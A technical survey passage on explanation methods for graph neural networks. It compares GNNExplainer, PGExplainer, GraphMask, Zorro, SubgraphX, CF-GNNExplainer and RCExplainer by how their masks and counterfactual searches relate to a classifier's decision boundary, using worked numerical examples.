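Edges *a* and *b* together are a sufficient subgraph, but networks with very different boundaries can produce the same mask. Suppose the target's own features contribute 0.6 or 1.5 to the logit instead of −0.5, while the edges contribute the same as before. At the common penalty, the best mask is identical in all three cases.

| Contribution of own features | Logit of full graph | Edges kept | Smallest deletion that changes the class | Logit of dropped edges alone |
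|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | a, b | a | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | a, b | a and b | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | a, b | none | 0.5 |

A user who sees only the mask can't tell whether the boundary is one deletion away, two deletions away or out of reach. The mask also doesn't show which edges to delete to reach the boundary in the fewest steps. In the first network, edges *a* and *b* both have a mask weight of 1, but deleting *a* changes the class and deleting *b* doesn't.

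The case in the last row also seems to occur in trained networks. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) tested the INSIDE-GNN method by removing the parts of each graph that its mask selected. On two datasets this changed the class of every positive example, but it worked much less often on negative ones. The paper suggests that removing nodes or edges cannot produce some class changes. Deletions would fail to change any class that a GNN assigns because a pattern is missing, since they can't create the pattern.

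In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) built a task in which each graph is a star with 6 to 12 coloured edges, and a GNN predicts whether one colour outnumbers another, such as black over blue. The GNN classified every example correctly, so it had to use all the black and blue edges. GNNExplainer selected no irrelevant edges but found only 16.8% of the relevant ones. It typically kept a single black edge, because one black edge and no blue ones is enough for the answer "more black".

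Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias because the search finds a small graph that would give the known answer, even though the GNN did not reach its answer that way. An explanation with a single black edge also doesn't show how far the graph is from the decision boundary. A star with five black and four blue edges is one deletion from a tie, and a star with five black edges and one blue edge is four deletions away, but both can have this same explanation.

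### What the dropped edges add

Comparing the edges a mask keeps with those it drops still gives some information about the boundary. In the first network in the table, the kept edges alone have a logit of 2.5 and the dropped edges alone have −1.5. These two graphs lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so any series of single edits that turns one into the other must cross it. Deleting *a* and then *b* from the kept edges gives logits of 0.5 and −0.5, so there is a crossing between the graph with only *b* and the graph with no edges.

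The same comparison separates the third network from the other two, because only the third still gives the dropped edges the positive class, but it doesn't separate the first from the second. It also requires running the GNN on the dropped edges, which GNNExplainer doesn't do during training. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) makes this test part of the goal. The chosen edges must be sufficient when kept and also necessary, meaning that removing them changes the class.

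There is also some evidence that masks work better when the predicted class can change. In *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), gradient methods did better than GNNExplainer on measures based on the predicted probabilities. The paper suggests that GNNExplainer may be better at finding neighbours that can change the class, and gradient methods better when only the model's confidence changes, but it does not test this separately.

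### The sign of the gradient

He and colleagues use edge gradients to explain which edges a mask keeps. An edge's gradient is the rate at which the logit changes with the edge's weight.

They start with a GNN that has one linear layer, two classes and no constant term, and that sums its messages. Its logit for node $v$ is a sum of one contribution from each neighbour $u$ with features $x_u$:

$$z_v = \sum_{u \in N_v} \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_u} \cdot x_u$$

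If the prediction is positive, the logit is highest when it includes every positive term and no negative ones, so the best mask under GNNExplainer's objective, without its penalties, keeps exactly the edges with a positive contribution. In this setting, several gradient methods also give the same scores as deleting each edge in turn.

With more layers, the logit is no longer a simple sum over edges. He et al. therefore vary the weight $\omega$ of one edge and hold the others fixed. If the gradient $\partial z/\partial\omega$ is positive for every $\omega$ from 0 to 1, raising the weight raises the logit, so the best weight is 1, and if the gradient is negative over the whole range, the best weight is 0.

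When this condition holds, the mask shows which way each edge pushes. Lowering the weight of a kept edge, or raising that of a dropped one, moves the masked graph towards the boundary. But the mask doesn't show how large these effects are, and the distance to the boundary depends on their size too. Deleting *a* from the original four-edge graph lowers the logit by 2, more than the 1.5 that separates the graph from the boundary. Deleting *b* lowers it by only 1. He and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity to the size of the gradients may be why plain gradients outperform GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

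The condition is strict because one mask value can affect several layers. Take a two-layer network in which a mask value $\omega$ scales the messages in both directions along an edge, and suppose that

$$z = -0.5 + 3\omega - 2\omega^2$$

The squared term arises because the target's own message travels to the neighbour and back, so the mask is applied to it twice. The logit is 0.5 with the edge and −0.5 without it, so deleting the edge changes the class. Yet the gradient is $3 - 4\omega$, which equals −1 at full weight, so a gradient computed on the original graph counts the edge as evidence against the predicted class.

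Ying and colleagues had raised a similar objection to gradient methods. They considered them unsuitable for graphs partly because a gradient can be large over only a small interval, while a real edge is either present or absent. Their method recomputes the gradient as the weights change, so it does not rely on the gradient at a single point. In the example, a weight that starts at 0.5 would rise towards 0.75, where the logit is highest, and a threshold of 0.5 would correctly keep the edge.

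### How often does the sign rule hold?

To test the theory, He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with a rule they call Positive Gradients, which scores an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of edge scores are proportional and 0 when no edge has a nonzero score in both.

The first task uses graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which ten are red, ten are blue and the rest are grey. A one-layer linear GNN predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The average similarity was 0.998, so GNNExplainer behaves almost exactly as the theory predicts when the network meets the theory's assumptions.

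This seems to conflict with the black and blue edges, where GNNExplainer kept only one of several supporting edges. One likely reason is that the GNN in that experiment has nonlinear layers after the sum. If one black edge already makes the GNN's prediction nearly certain, keeping another edge increases the size penalty more than it reduces the loss. The red and blue task is also a weak test of whether the mask keeps every supporting edge, because red nodes are so rare that a node with 100 neighbours would have only 0.5 red neighbours on average.

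In the second task, a four-layer GNN predicts the number of steps from the nearest infected node to the target in random graphs with 1,000 nodes. The average similarity was 0.847, which is harder to interpret because a mask that kept every edge would score 0.77 if 60% of the edges had positive gradients. The masks had also probably not converged, since the reported 100 training steps at a learning rate of 0.003 would barely move their values from 0.5.

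He and colleagues then checked the condition on real data. They trained three common kinds of GNN with one to five layers on five node classification datasets and three graph classification datasets. They lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the gradient changed sign. It did so for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, with slightly more in the more nonlinear networks, and for almost all edges in graph classification.

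The sign result therefore covers most edges when a GNN classifies nodes and hardly any when it classifies whole graphs. The type of task may not be the cause, because the graph classifiers also used layer normalisation, which rescales a representation and can make the effect of one edge depend on the rest of that representation. Three of the graph classifiers also performed exactly at chance, so their gradients may not reflect any useful pattern.

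In most of the networks, more gradients changed from positive at full weight to negative at low weight than the reverse. He et al. think GNNExplainer may still keep such edges, because its penalties favour weights near 0 or 1. But if the logit is higher at both ends of the weight range than in the middle, gradient descent can settle at either end, and the starting weight may decide whether the explanation includes the edge.

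They acknowledge that their theory mostly covers linear GNNs with two classes and that it considers edges individually, so it can miss dependencies between them. For example, suppose a neighbour's own message adds −1 to the logit and a message it relays from a node behind it adds 2. If the nearer edge has weight $e_1$ and the further edge has weight $e_2$, the logit contains $2e_1e_2 - e_1$. The gradient for $e_1$ is $2e_2 - 1$, which does not depend on $e_1$, so its sign is constant for any fixed $e_2$ other than 0.5 and the condition holds. But the nearer edge supports the class when the further edge is present and opposes it when the further edge is absent.

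### Evidence against the class

In the four-edge example, edges *c* and *d* both end with a weight of 0, although *c* counts against the class and *d* has no effect. The loss pushes *c* down, while only the size penalty pushes *d* down. With plain gradient descent, *c* falls much faster, so the weights would differ if training stopped early. Adam's rescaling removes most of this difference.

As a result, a user can't tell whether restoring a dropped edge would move the graph towards the boundary or have no effect. Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer, who devised the red and blue task, had already observed that GNNExplainer does not distinguish opposing evidence from irrelevant evidence. He et al. show that the sign result explains this failure and also provides a remedy.

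Training a second mask with the other class as the target solves this problem. Every gradient then changes sign, so the second mask keeps the edges that count against the original prediction. For the four-edge node, the first mask is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 1, −1, 0), so *c* and *d*, which are both 0 in the first mask, now have different values.

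In the red and blue task, this difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. However, each red or blue neighbour should count about equally there, so the signs alone are nearly enough to reproduce the gradients. In the four-edge example, where the gradients are (2, 1, −1, 0), subtracting the masks does not recover the larger effect of *a*.

In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead give each node a positive or negative score whose size reflects its contribution. In sentences that a GNN classified as positive, their method gave words such as "moving" positive scores and words such as "tragedy" negative ones. They can compute these contributions exactly, but only for a GNN built entirely from polynomial operations. The scores apply to nodes and features,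 not edges.

Reversing the target is more complicated with more than two classes. When He and colleagues added green nodes to the task, the gradients for a red prediction no longer marked edges to other colours as negative, because the GNN could learn separate evidence for each colour. An edge to a green node can raise the green logit without changing the red one, which still moves the graph towards the boundary between red and green, where the two logits are equal. To find all such edges with GNNExplainer, a user would have to train one mask for each competing class.

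## Can masks be shared across inputs or made strictly on or off?

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every prediction. Luo and colleagues point out that this is impractical when a user wants to explain many nodes, and that masks learned one at a time reveal little about how the GNN behaves in general. Its masks consist of fractions that match no real graph. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) argue in *Zorro* that people find fractional masks hard to interpret. A GNN may also respond unreliably to fractional edges, because its training graphs had none.

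PGExplainer shares its masks across inputs but still trains on fractional edges. Zorro and SubgraphX make strict on-or-off choices but start again for every input. GraphMask tries to share masks across inputs and also make them strictly on or off.

### One network for many inputs

PGExplainer has the same goal as GNNExplainer, a small subgraph that preserves the prediction. But it doesn't learn a separate number for each edge. It trains a small neural network that computes an edge's score from the GNN's final embeddings of the two nodes that the edge joins. For the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the score is

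$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j]) \quad\text{or}\quad \omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v])$$

where MLP is the small network and the semicolons join the embeddings into one list. The first form is for classifying whole graphs. The second is for classifying a node $v$ and includes that node's embedding, because an edge can matter for one node's class and not for another's. The sigmoid of the score, $\theta_{ij} = \sigma(\omega_{ij})$, is the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation.

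In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, each embedding had 20 numbers and the network had one hidden layer of 64 units. For node classification, this gives the network about 4,000 parameters, regardless of the graph's size.

Training requires random subgraphs, but tossing a coin for each edge would give no gradient, because a slightly higher probability leaves most tosses unchanged. PGExplainer therefore draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes a weight

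$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln \epsilon - \ln(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

All the randomness comes from $\epsilon$, which does not depend on the network, so the gradient can pass through $\omega_{ij}$. The temperature $\tau$ determines how close the weights come to 0 and 1. The table shows three draws for an edge with a score of 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

| Random number ε | Sum before dividing by τ | Weight at τ = 2 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
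|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.20 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.20 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

At either temperature, the weight exceeds one half in 73% of draws, so rounding it would reproduce the coin toss. The low temperature gives nearly binary weights but a poor gradient. The derivative of the weight with respect to the score is $\hat e(1-\hat e)/\tau$, which for the middle draw is 0.12 at $\tau = 2$ and 0.0005 at $\tau = 0.1$. Luo and colleagues found that relatively high temperatures worked well, and lowered $\tau$ from 5 to 2 during training. Even at $\tau = 2$, only about 4% of draws for this edge fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so the GNN almost never runs on a real subgraph.

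For each training input $i$, PGExplainer draws $K$ weighted graphs $\hat G^{(i,k)}$ and runs the GNN on them. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\Psi$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_c P\big(c \mid G^{(i)}\big) \ln P\big(c \mid \hat G^{(i,k)}\big)$$

together with GNNExplainer's penalties for size and indecision. Because this averages the loss over random graphs, PGExplainer avoids GNNExplainer's Jensen step, although its random graphs are fractional too.

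After training, the network scores each edge of a new graph once, with no further gradient steps. The user then keeps the highest-scoring edges. As with GNNExplainer, this selection doesn't test whether those edges are sufficient.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues report training time separately in *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*. On BA-SHAPES, GNNExplainer took 0.65 seconds per explanation, while PGExplainer took 0.01 seconds after 4.6 seconds of training. At those speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time from the eighth explanation onward. On MUTAG, where training took 43 seconds, it takes less total time only from the 107th. The speed-up of up to 108 times reported in the original PGExplainer paper excludes training time.

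The network also cannot distinguish edges whose end nodes have the same embeddings, because it represents an edge only by those embeddings. In a task by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, a GNN compares the numbers of black and blue edges in a star. All the outer nodes start with the same features and receive no messages, so their embeddings are identical, and PGExplainer would give every edge the same score, whatever its colour.

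### Gates that can close completely

GraphMask, the method that Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested on this task, also trains one network over many inputs, but it masks messages instead of edges. Each edge has a separate gate $z$ in every layer $k$ of the GNN. When the gate is closed, a learned baseline $b^{(k)}$ takes the place of the message:

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

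The baseline is used because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of them are removed. Some edges may matter only because they add to the number of neighbours. In the earlier example of a network that averages its messages, replacing edge *d* with a baseline of 0 would leave the average at 0.5, whereas deleting the edge raises it to 0.67.

The network that sets the gates reads the message itself, which depends on the edge's colour, as well as the two nodes' representations from the layer below. It draws gates with nearly the same formula as PGExplainer, at a temperature of 1/3, but then stretches the result $s$ beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips it:

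$$z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(r - l) + l)\big), \qquad l < 0,\; r > 1$$

This is the hard concrete distribution. (The formula in the paper's appendix swaps $l$ and $r$, which would close the gates that should open.) With $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, for example, an edge with a score of 1 gets a gate of exactly 0 in 14% of draws, exactly 1 in 55% and a fraction in the rest. Exact zeros matter because even a heavily weakened message can carry information to the next layer. In the experiments, the gates ended up close to fully open or fully closed.

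Where GNNExplainer rewards extra confidence, GraphMask looks for the smallest number of open gates that keeps the output within a fixed distance of the original:

$$\min_{\pi,\, b}\; \#\{\text{open gates}\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)\big] \leq \beta$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the parameters of the gate network, $f(G)$ and $f(G_S)$ are the GNN's outputs without and with the gates, $D$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta = 0.03$ is the limit on $D$. During training, a multiplier on $D - \beta$ rises while $D$ exceeds $\beta$.

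For the four-edge node, whose logit is $-0.5 + 2a + b - c + 0d$, GNNExplainer's mask of *a* and *b* raises the probability of the positive class from 0.82 to 0.92. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, this change is 0.06, which exceeds the limit. Keeping only *a*, with a baseline of 0, reproduces 0.82 exactly with one open gate. GraphMask's constraint therefore tends to keep the masked prediction about as far from the boundary as the original one. But the same multiplier covers the whole training set, so the limit holds on average, and the user has to run the gated GNN to check whether a single prediction has changed class.

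Sharing the network also removes most of the hindsight bias that Schlichtkrull and colleagues found in GNNExplainer. On the task with black and blue edges, GraphMask found every relevant edge, with an F1 score of 99.4%. With gates trained separately for each input, its F1 fell to 41.2%, not far above GNNExplainer's 28.7%. The two versions of GraphMask use nearly the same masking method, so the drop is good evidence that fitting each input separately causes much of the bias.

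Schlichtkrull and colleagues give a second reason why GraphMask resists this bias. At each layer, its gate network takes as input only what the GNN has computed so far, so it can't use the final prediction to choose the mask. PGExplainer lacks this protection because it uses the target node's final embedding, which already determines the predicted class.

Unlike a mask with one number per edge, separate gates for each layer can show in which layers the GNN uses an edge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to a three-layer GNN that answers questions by linking mentions of people, places and things across documents. The gates kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. About half of the kept edges were in the first layer. GNNExplainer gave that layer only 4.3% of its total score, yet removing all its edges lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, compared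 with 7 points for the last layer. One type of edge, which joins mentions with no other connection, was useful only in the first layer.

However, closing a gate leaves the edge in the graph. The GNN still counts the neighbour and receives a stand-in message from it, and the same edge can be open in one layer and closed in the next. GraphMask therefore makes strictly on-or-off choices without producing a smaller graph. The distinction affects results, since Di Mauro and colleagues got different outcomes from GNNExplainer depending on whether its mask acted on the edges or on the messages.

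### Searching without fractions

Zorro and SubgraphX don't need gradients, so they don't need fractional mask values. Both treat the GNN as a black box and select whole nodes instead of edges.

Zorro looks for a small set of nodes and features that preserves the predicted class even when everything else is random. It scores a set by the share of random replacements that leave the class unchanged, the same measure Olatunji and Funke applied to GraphLIME. Funke and colleagues call this share RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory. Zorro starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the node or feature that raises the share most, until the share passes a threshold such as 0.85 or 0.98.

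Zorro's criterion is stricter than ordinary sufficiency. In the four-edge example, *a* and *b* are each sufficient when the other messages are absent. Suppose instead that each of the other messages is present half the time. The class is then always positive with *a* fixed, but positive in only 75% of cases with *b* fixed, because it turns negative when *c* is present without *a*. Zorro would therefore accept the neighbour behind *a* as an explanation and reject the one behind *b*. Its score measures how much of the surrounding region lies on the same side of the boundary, which a sufficient subgraph alone does not show.

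Funke and colleagues also let Zorro continue after it found a first explanation, using only parts of the input that it had not yet selected. For about half of the 300 nodes they tested, it found two to ten explanations that did not overlap, so a single mask, hard or soft, can easily leave out other evidence that would have been enough to support the prediction.

Zorro requires many GNN runs. It first ranks every node and feature, using 100 random versions of the input for each. For a typical Cora paper, with 19 nodes in its computation graph and 1,433 features, this takes about 145,000 runs. Each later step considers the ten best remaining nodes and the ten best remaining features, which takes up to 2,000 more runs. On a synthetic dataset with only ten features, Zorro took 7 to 15 seconds per node, compared with 0.30 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.05 seconds for a trained PGExplainer.

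SubgraphX starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which nodes to remove. Each branch of the tree is a series of removals. The search returns to branches that have scored well but also tries less-explored ones, and it stops extending a branch once the subgraph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so its explanations are always connected.

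It scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, treating the whole subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. In each of $T$ random samples it picks a group $S_t$ of the other players and measures how much the subgraph $G_i$ adds to the predicted probability:

$$\text{Score}(G_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(S_t \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S_t)\big]$$

In the four-edge example, *a* and *b* score 1 when treated as a single player and the output is the class. This is less than the sum of their separate Shapley values, 0.83 and 0.33, because each edge can partly replace the other.

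One step down the tree can take 2,400 runs of the GNN, with 100 samples per subgraph and up to 12 possible removals. Yuan and colleagues report 78 seconds per molecule for graphs of about 25 nodes, compared with 16 seconds for GNNExplainer. Funke and colleagues needed more than an hour per node on their synthetic dataset.

Zorro and SubgraphX both make strict choices, but neither runs the GNN on the smaller graph. Zorro keeps every edge and randomises features. SubgraphX removes nodes when it builds its search tree, but only sets their features to zero when it scores the result, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure. A high score therefore does not guarantee that the GNN would assign the same class to the subgraph on its own.

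### What each method can say about a new input

| Method | What it masks | When the cost falls | What it offers for an unseen input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | edges, with one weight for all layers | mostly in training | immediate scores, based on patterns in the training inputs |
| GraphMask | messages, with a gate per edge and layer | mostly in training | immediate gates, and a gated prediction to compare with the original |
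| Zorro | nodes and features | at every explanation | a new search, with a measured chance that the class survives |
| SubgraphX | nodes, in connected groups | at every explanation | a new search, with an estimated contribution to the prediction |

The shared methods explain a new input quickly because they rely on its resemblance to the training inputs. Luo and colleagues trained PGExplainer on between 1 and 30 inputs and tested it on held-out ones. Its results improved and varied less as the number of training inputs grew, and a handful was often enough. But the synthetic graphs in these tests repeat the same few motifs, so they suit a shared rule. If a GNN classified an unusual molecule for a reason absent from the training inputs, PGExplainer would still return edge scores, with no warning that they might be wrong. Zorro and SubgraphX instead test the GNN's response to the specific input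 being explained.

The scores in the original papers are now mainly of historical interest. PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer on all six datasets in its own paper, including BA-COMMUNITY (0.945 to 0.836). But when Funke and colleagues ran both methods on that dataset, only 19% of the nodes PGExplainer picked belonged to the correct motif, compared with 40% for GNNExplainer. Researchers also disagree about what counts as correct. On MUTAG, Luo and colleagues treat carbon rings as a mistake because the rings occur in both classes, while Yuan and colleagues count them as a success for SubgraphX.

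In recent node classification tests in *Measuring What Matters*, GraphMask's edge scores had the lowest pertinence of eight methods (0.43), and GraphMask took almost four times as long as GNNExplainer. A trained gate network should be much faster, so the paper may have fitted GraphMask separately to each input, which would also have brought back the hindsight bias.

The designs have lasted better than the scores. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) describes an edge network like PGExplainer's as a common component of self-explaining GNNs, which learn to classify and to explain at the same time. These models typically sample edges during training but use the soft mask directly afterwards, so edge weights are again fractions instead of strictly on or off. The paper also identifies a weakness in any edge score computed from embeddings, which is that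 running the method again on its own explanation changes the embeddings and therefore the scores.

*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) combines a shared edge network with masks on messages. It divides by the number of neighbours in the original graph, so a mask with every weight at 1 returns exactly the original output. *MPGE* (2026), a method for molecules, uses a soft mask only to rank the edges. It then tests real subgraphs in that order and uses the final one as the explanation. This handles fractional weights more directly than the four older methods do, but it may not find the smallest subgraph because it follows a single ranking.

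SeeExplainer, the July 2026 method for joint edge effects, deletes whole clusters of edges instead of learning a mask. Chen and colleagues argue that PGExplainer, GraphMask and SubgraphX miss joint effects because they score edges one at a time. This is partly true of PGExplainer and GraphMask, which give each edge an independent probability, as GNNExplainer does, although their losses depend on many edges at once. It is not true of SubgraphX, which scores each subgraph as a whole. SeeExplainer also chooses its clusters from the shape of the graph, without using the GNN, so it could split a nitro group between two clusters and miss the joint effect of its edges.

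## How is the boundary itself located?

To locate the boundary near an input, a method has to find a graph on the other side of it. If $\Delta(G, G')$ is the number of edits that turn graph $G$ into graph $G'$, and $\Phi$ is the classifier, the search is

$$\min_{G'} \; \Delta(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(G') \neq \Phi(G)$$

For the four-edge node, with logit $z = -0.5 + 2a + b - c + 0d$, the solution is to delete *a*, which gives a logit of −0.5. A search with fractional weights finds the same answer, because it crosses the boundary when the weight of *a* is 0.25, which rounds down to 0.

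Rounding does not always work. If the node's own features contributed −1.3, the full graph would have a logit of 0.7 and the crossing would lie at a weight of 0.65. Rounding this weight to 1 restores the original graph, even though deleting *a* would still change the class. A method that searches with fractional weights therefore also has to test real graphs.

### From a keeping mask to a crossing mask

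CF-GNNExplainer, which Ana Lucic and colleagues published in 2022, changes GNNExplainer's objective so that the mask looks for a different class. It learns one number per edge, passes it through a sigmoid and deletes the edges whose weight is below 0.5. In the form that *Beyond Edge Deletion* and *MPGE* describe, the loss is

$$\mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(G') = \Phi(G)\big]\,\ln P(\hat y \mid \tilde G) \;+\; \beta\,\Delta(G, G')$$

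where $\hat y$ is the original class, $\tilde G$ the graph with fractional weights and $G'$ the graph after rounding. GNNExplainer minimises $-\ln P$, so the sign of the prediction term is reversed. The size penalty is reversed too, because it now charges for deleted edges instead of kept ones. *MPGE* calls this direction essential, since a charge for kept edges would reward the method for deleting more than it needs to.

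The factor in front of $\ln P$ is 1 while the rounded graph keeps its class and 0 once the class changes. For the four-edge node, the prediction term lowers the weight of *a* twice as fast as that of *b*. When *a* falls below 0.5, rounding deletes it and the class changes. Then only the distance penalty is active, and it raises the weights again. The search can cross the boundary several times this way, and CF-GNNExplainer keeps the smallest change that flipped the class.

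The gradient of the loss is weakest when the boundary is far away. The derivative of $\ln P$ with respect to the logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the original class. For the full four-edge graph, $1-p$ is 0.18, so the loss pulls edge *a* towards deletion with a strength of 2 × 0.18 = 0.36. If the search starts at full weights, any $\beta$ above 0.36 cancels this pull, and the mask never moves. At a logit of 5, the pull would be only 0.013. *MPGE* uses a $\beta$ of 0.5 for its version of the method, so a failed search may reflect the loss more than the distance to the boundary.

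How a method turns its mask into a real graph can matter even more. *MPGE* tested this on 24 molecules from BBBP, a dataset of compounds labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain, with three GNNs each. Explanations could delete at most eight edges and no more than 35% of the total. CF-GNNExplainer's own procedure, which rounds the mask at a fixed threshold, changed the class in 1.4% of cases, while deleting edges one at a time in the order given by the same masks changed it in 54.2%. The masks ranked useful edges near the top, but rounding lost most of that information.

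Sun and colleagues use one formula for both kinds of mask and allow it to add edges. For each existing edge they learn a number between 0 and 1 that says how far to remove it, and for each missing edge a number that says how far to add it. The user then chooses one of three modes, each of which maximises a different quantity:

| Mode | Purpose | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | keep the prediction | log-probability of the original class |
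| Promote | correct a wrong prediction | lead of the desired class over the best other class, up to κ |
| Attack | break a prediction | lead of the best other class over the original class, up to κ |

The cap κ helps locate the boundary because going further doesn't improve the objective once the new class leads by κ. In the image experiments, κ was 0.2, which with two classes means probabilities of 0.6 for the new class and 0.4 for the original, or a logit of −0.41 for the original class. In the four-edge example, the mask would reach that point when *a* has a weight of about 0.05. Preserve mode has no such cap and moves away from the boundary, as GNNExplainer does.

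But the shared formula also gives a small reward for every deleted edge in all three modes. This suits Preserve mode, which looks for a small subgraph, but in Attack mode it favours larger changes. Sun and colleagues limit the result to five deletions and five additions, so Attack mode finds a nearby boundary crossing, but not necessarily the nearest one.

They applied the modes to a GNN that recognises objects in photographs using a graph linking objects that often appear together. Promote mode raised the GNN's mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the correct objects, from 83.0% to 90.4%, while Attack mode lowered it to 25.2%. Promote mode requires the correct answer, so the gain would not carry over to new photographs, but both results show that changing a few edges can move many predictions across the boundary.

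### Boundaries that many inputs share

CF-GNNExplainer and Attack mode search from scratch for each input graph, and the boundary crossing they find can depend on incidental details of that graph. Bajaj and colleagues designed RCExplainer to use pieces of the boundary that many training graphs share. It works with the embedding from the GNN's last convolution layer, where the boundary consists of flat pieces.

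RCExplainer finds these pieces by sampling training graphs. For a graph with embedding $\alpha_0$, let $d(\alpha)$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest outputs. The method computes

$$w = \nabla d(\alpha_0), \qquad b = d(\alpha_0) - w^\top \alpha_0$$

and uses the flat surface $w^\top x + b = 0$, where the gap would close if the network stayed linear all the way from $\alpha_0$. (The paper defines the outputs as probabilities, but the calculation gives a flat piece of the boundary only for logits.) If a single linear layer follows the embedding, the surface is exactly the boundary between the two classes. With more layers, the network can bend before the gap closes, and the surface may then miss the true boundary.

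RCExplainer next selects a few surfaces that together enclose many graphs of one class and few others. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the surface with the lowest ratio

$$\frac{\text{graphs of the class that it cuts off} + \varepsilon}{\text{graphs of other classes that it cuts off}}$$

Suppose one surface would cut off 30 graphs of other classes and 5 of the right class, while another would cut off 20 and 1. The ratios of right-class to other-class graphs cut off are about 0.17 and 0.05, so RCExplainer adds the second surface, which has the lower ratio. It stops adding surfaces once the region contains no more graphs of other classes than it would if every sampled surface were used. It then sets aside the graphs in this region and repeats the procedure on the rest, so one class can have several regions. RCExplainer chooses surfaces greedily because finding the best subset is NP-hard.

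The regions are used to train a small network that scores edges from the embeddings of their two end nodes, as PGExplainer's does. Let $M$ be its mask. RCExplainer runs the GNN on two weighted graphs: $G_\theta$, with edge weights $M$, and $G'_\theta$, with weights $1 - M$. The first approximates the explanation alone and the second approximates what remains without it. If $B_i(G)$ is the value of $w_i^\top x + b_i$ for the embedding of $G$, its sign shows which side of surface $i$ the graph is on. The two main terms of the loss are

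$$L_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(-B_i(G)\,B_i(G_\theta)\big), \qquad L_{\text{opp}} = \min_i\, \sigma\big(B_i(G)\,B_i(G'_\theta)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of surfaces around the region. $L_{\text{same}}$ is low when the explanation lies on the same side of every surface as the input. $L_{\text{opp}}$ is low when the remainder lies on the other side of at least one. The full loss is

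$$\lambda L_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{opp}} + \beta R_{\text{sparse}} + \mu R_{\text{discrete}}$$

The last two terms penalise large masks and fractional weights.

The table applies these terms to the four-edge node, with the logit as the only surface and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Explanation | Logit of explanation | Logit of remainder | Same-side term | Opposite-side term | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
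| a | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| a, b | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Minimizing the loss rules out *b*, which is sufficient for the class but not necessary. However, the loss is lower for *a* and *b* together than for *a* alone, because it falls as the remainder moves further past the boundary. The size penalty must exceed 0.15 per edge before *a* alone becomes the best answer. RCExplainer therefore uses the boundary to choose edges, but whether it finds the smallest change depends on that penalty.

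Leaving a region also does not guarantee a new class, because a class can have several regions and the remainder can move from one to another. RCExplainer outputs every edge with a score above 0.5 without running the GNN on the result, so a user who needs a counterfactual has to check it.

Bajaj and colleagues tested RCExplainer on two sets of molecules, Mutagenicity and NCI1, and on BA-2motifs, where each synthetic graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle. They removed each explanation from its graph and measured the fall in the GNN's confidence. RCExplainer caused the largest fall at every explanation size they tested, and CF-GNNExplainer did best among the other published methods. A version of RCExplainer that used the class probabilities instead of the extracted surfaces did clearly worse. This is the best evidence that the surfaces help, because the two versions were otherwise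 the same. But a fall in confidence measures flipping only indirectly, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the class unchanged and a smaller one from 0.55 to 0.45 changes it.

To test the effect of noise, Bajaj and colleagues altered up to 30% of a graph's nodes and edges without changing its class, then compared the new explanation with the eight highest-ranked edges of the old one. RCExplainer's explanations changed least on all three datasets. PGExplainer came close on Mutagenicity, which they attribute to recurring structures in the molecules, such as carbon rings. GNNExplainer did worst on most datasets.

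Once trained, RCExplainer no longer needs the surfaces. It took 0.01 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity, compared with 4.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer.

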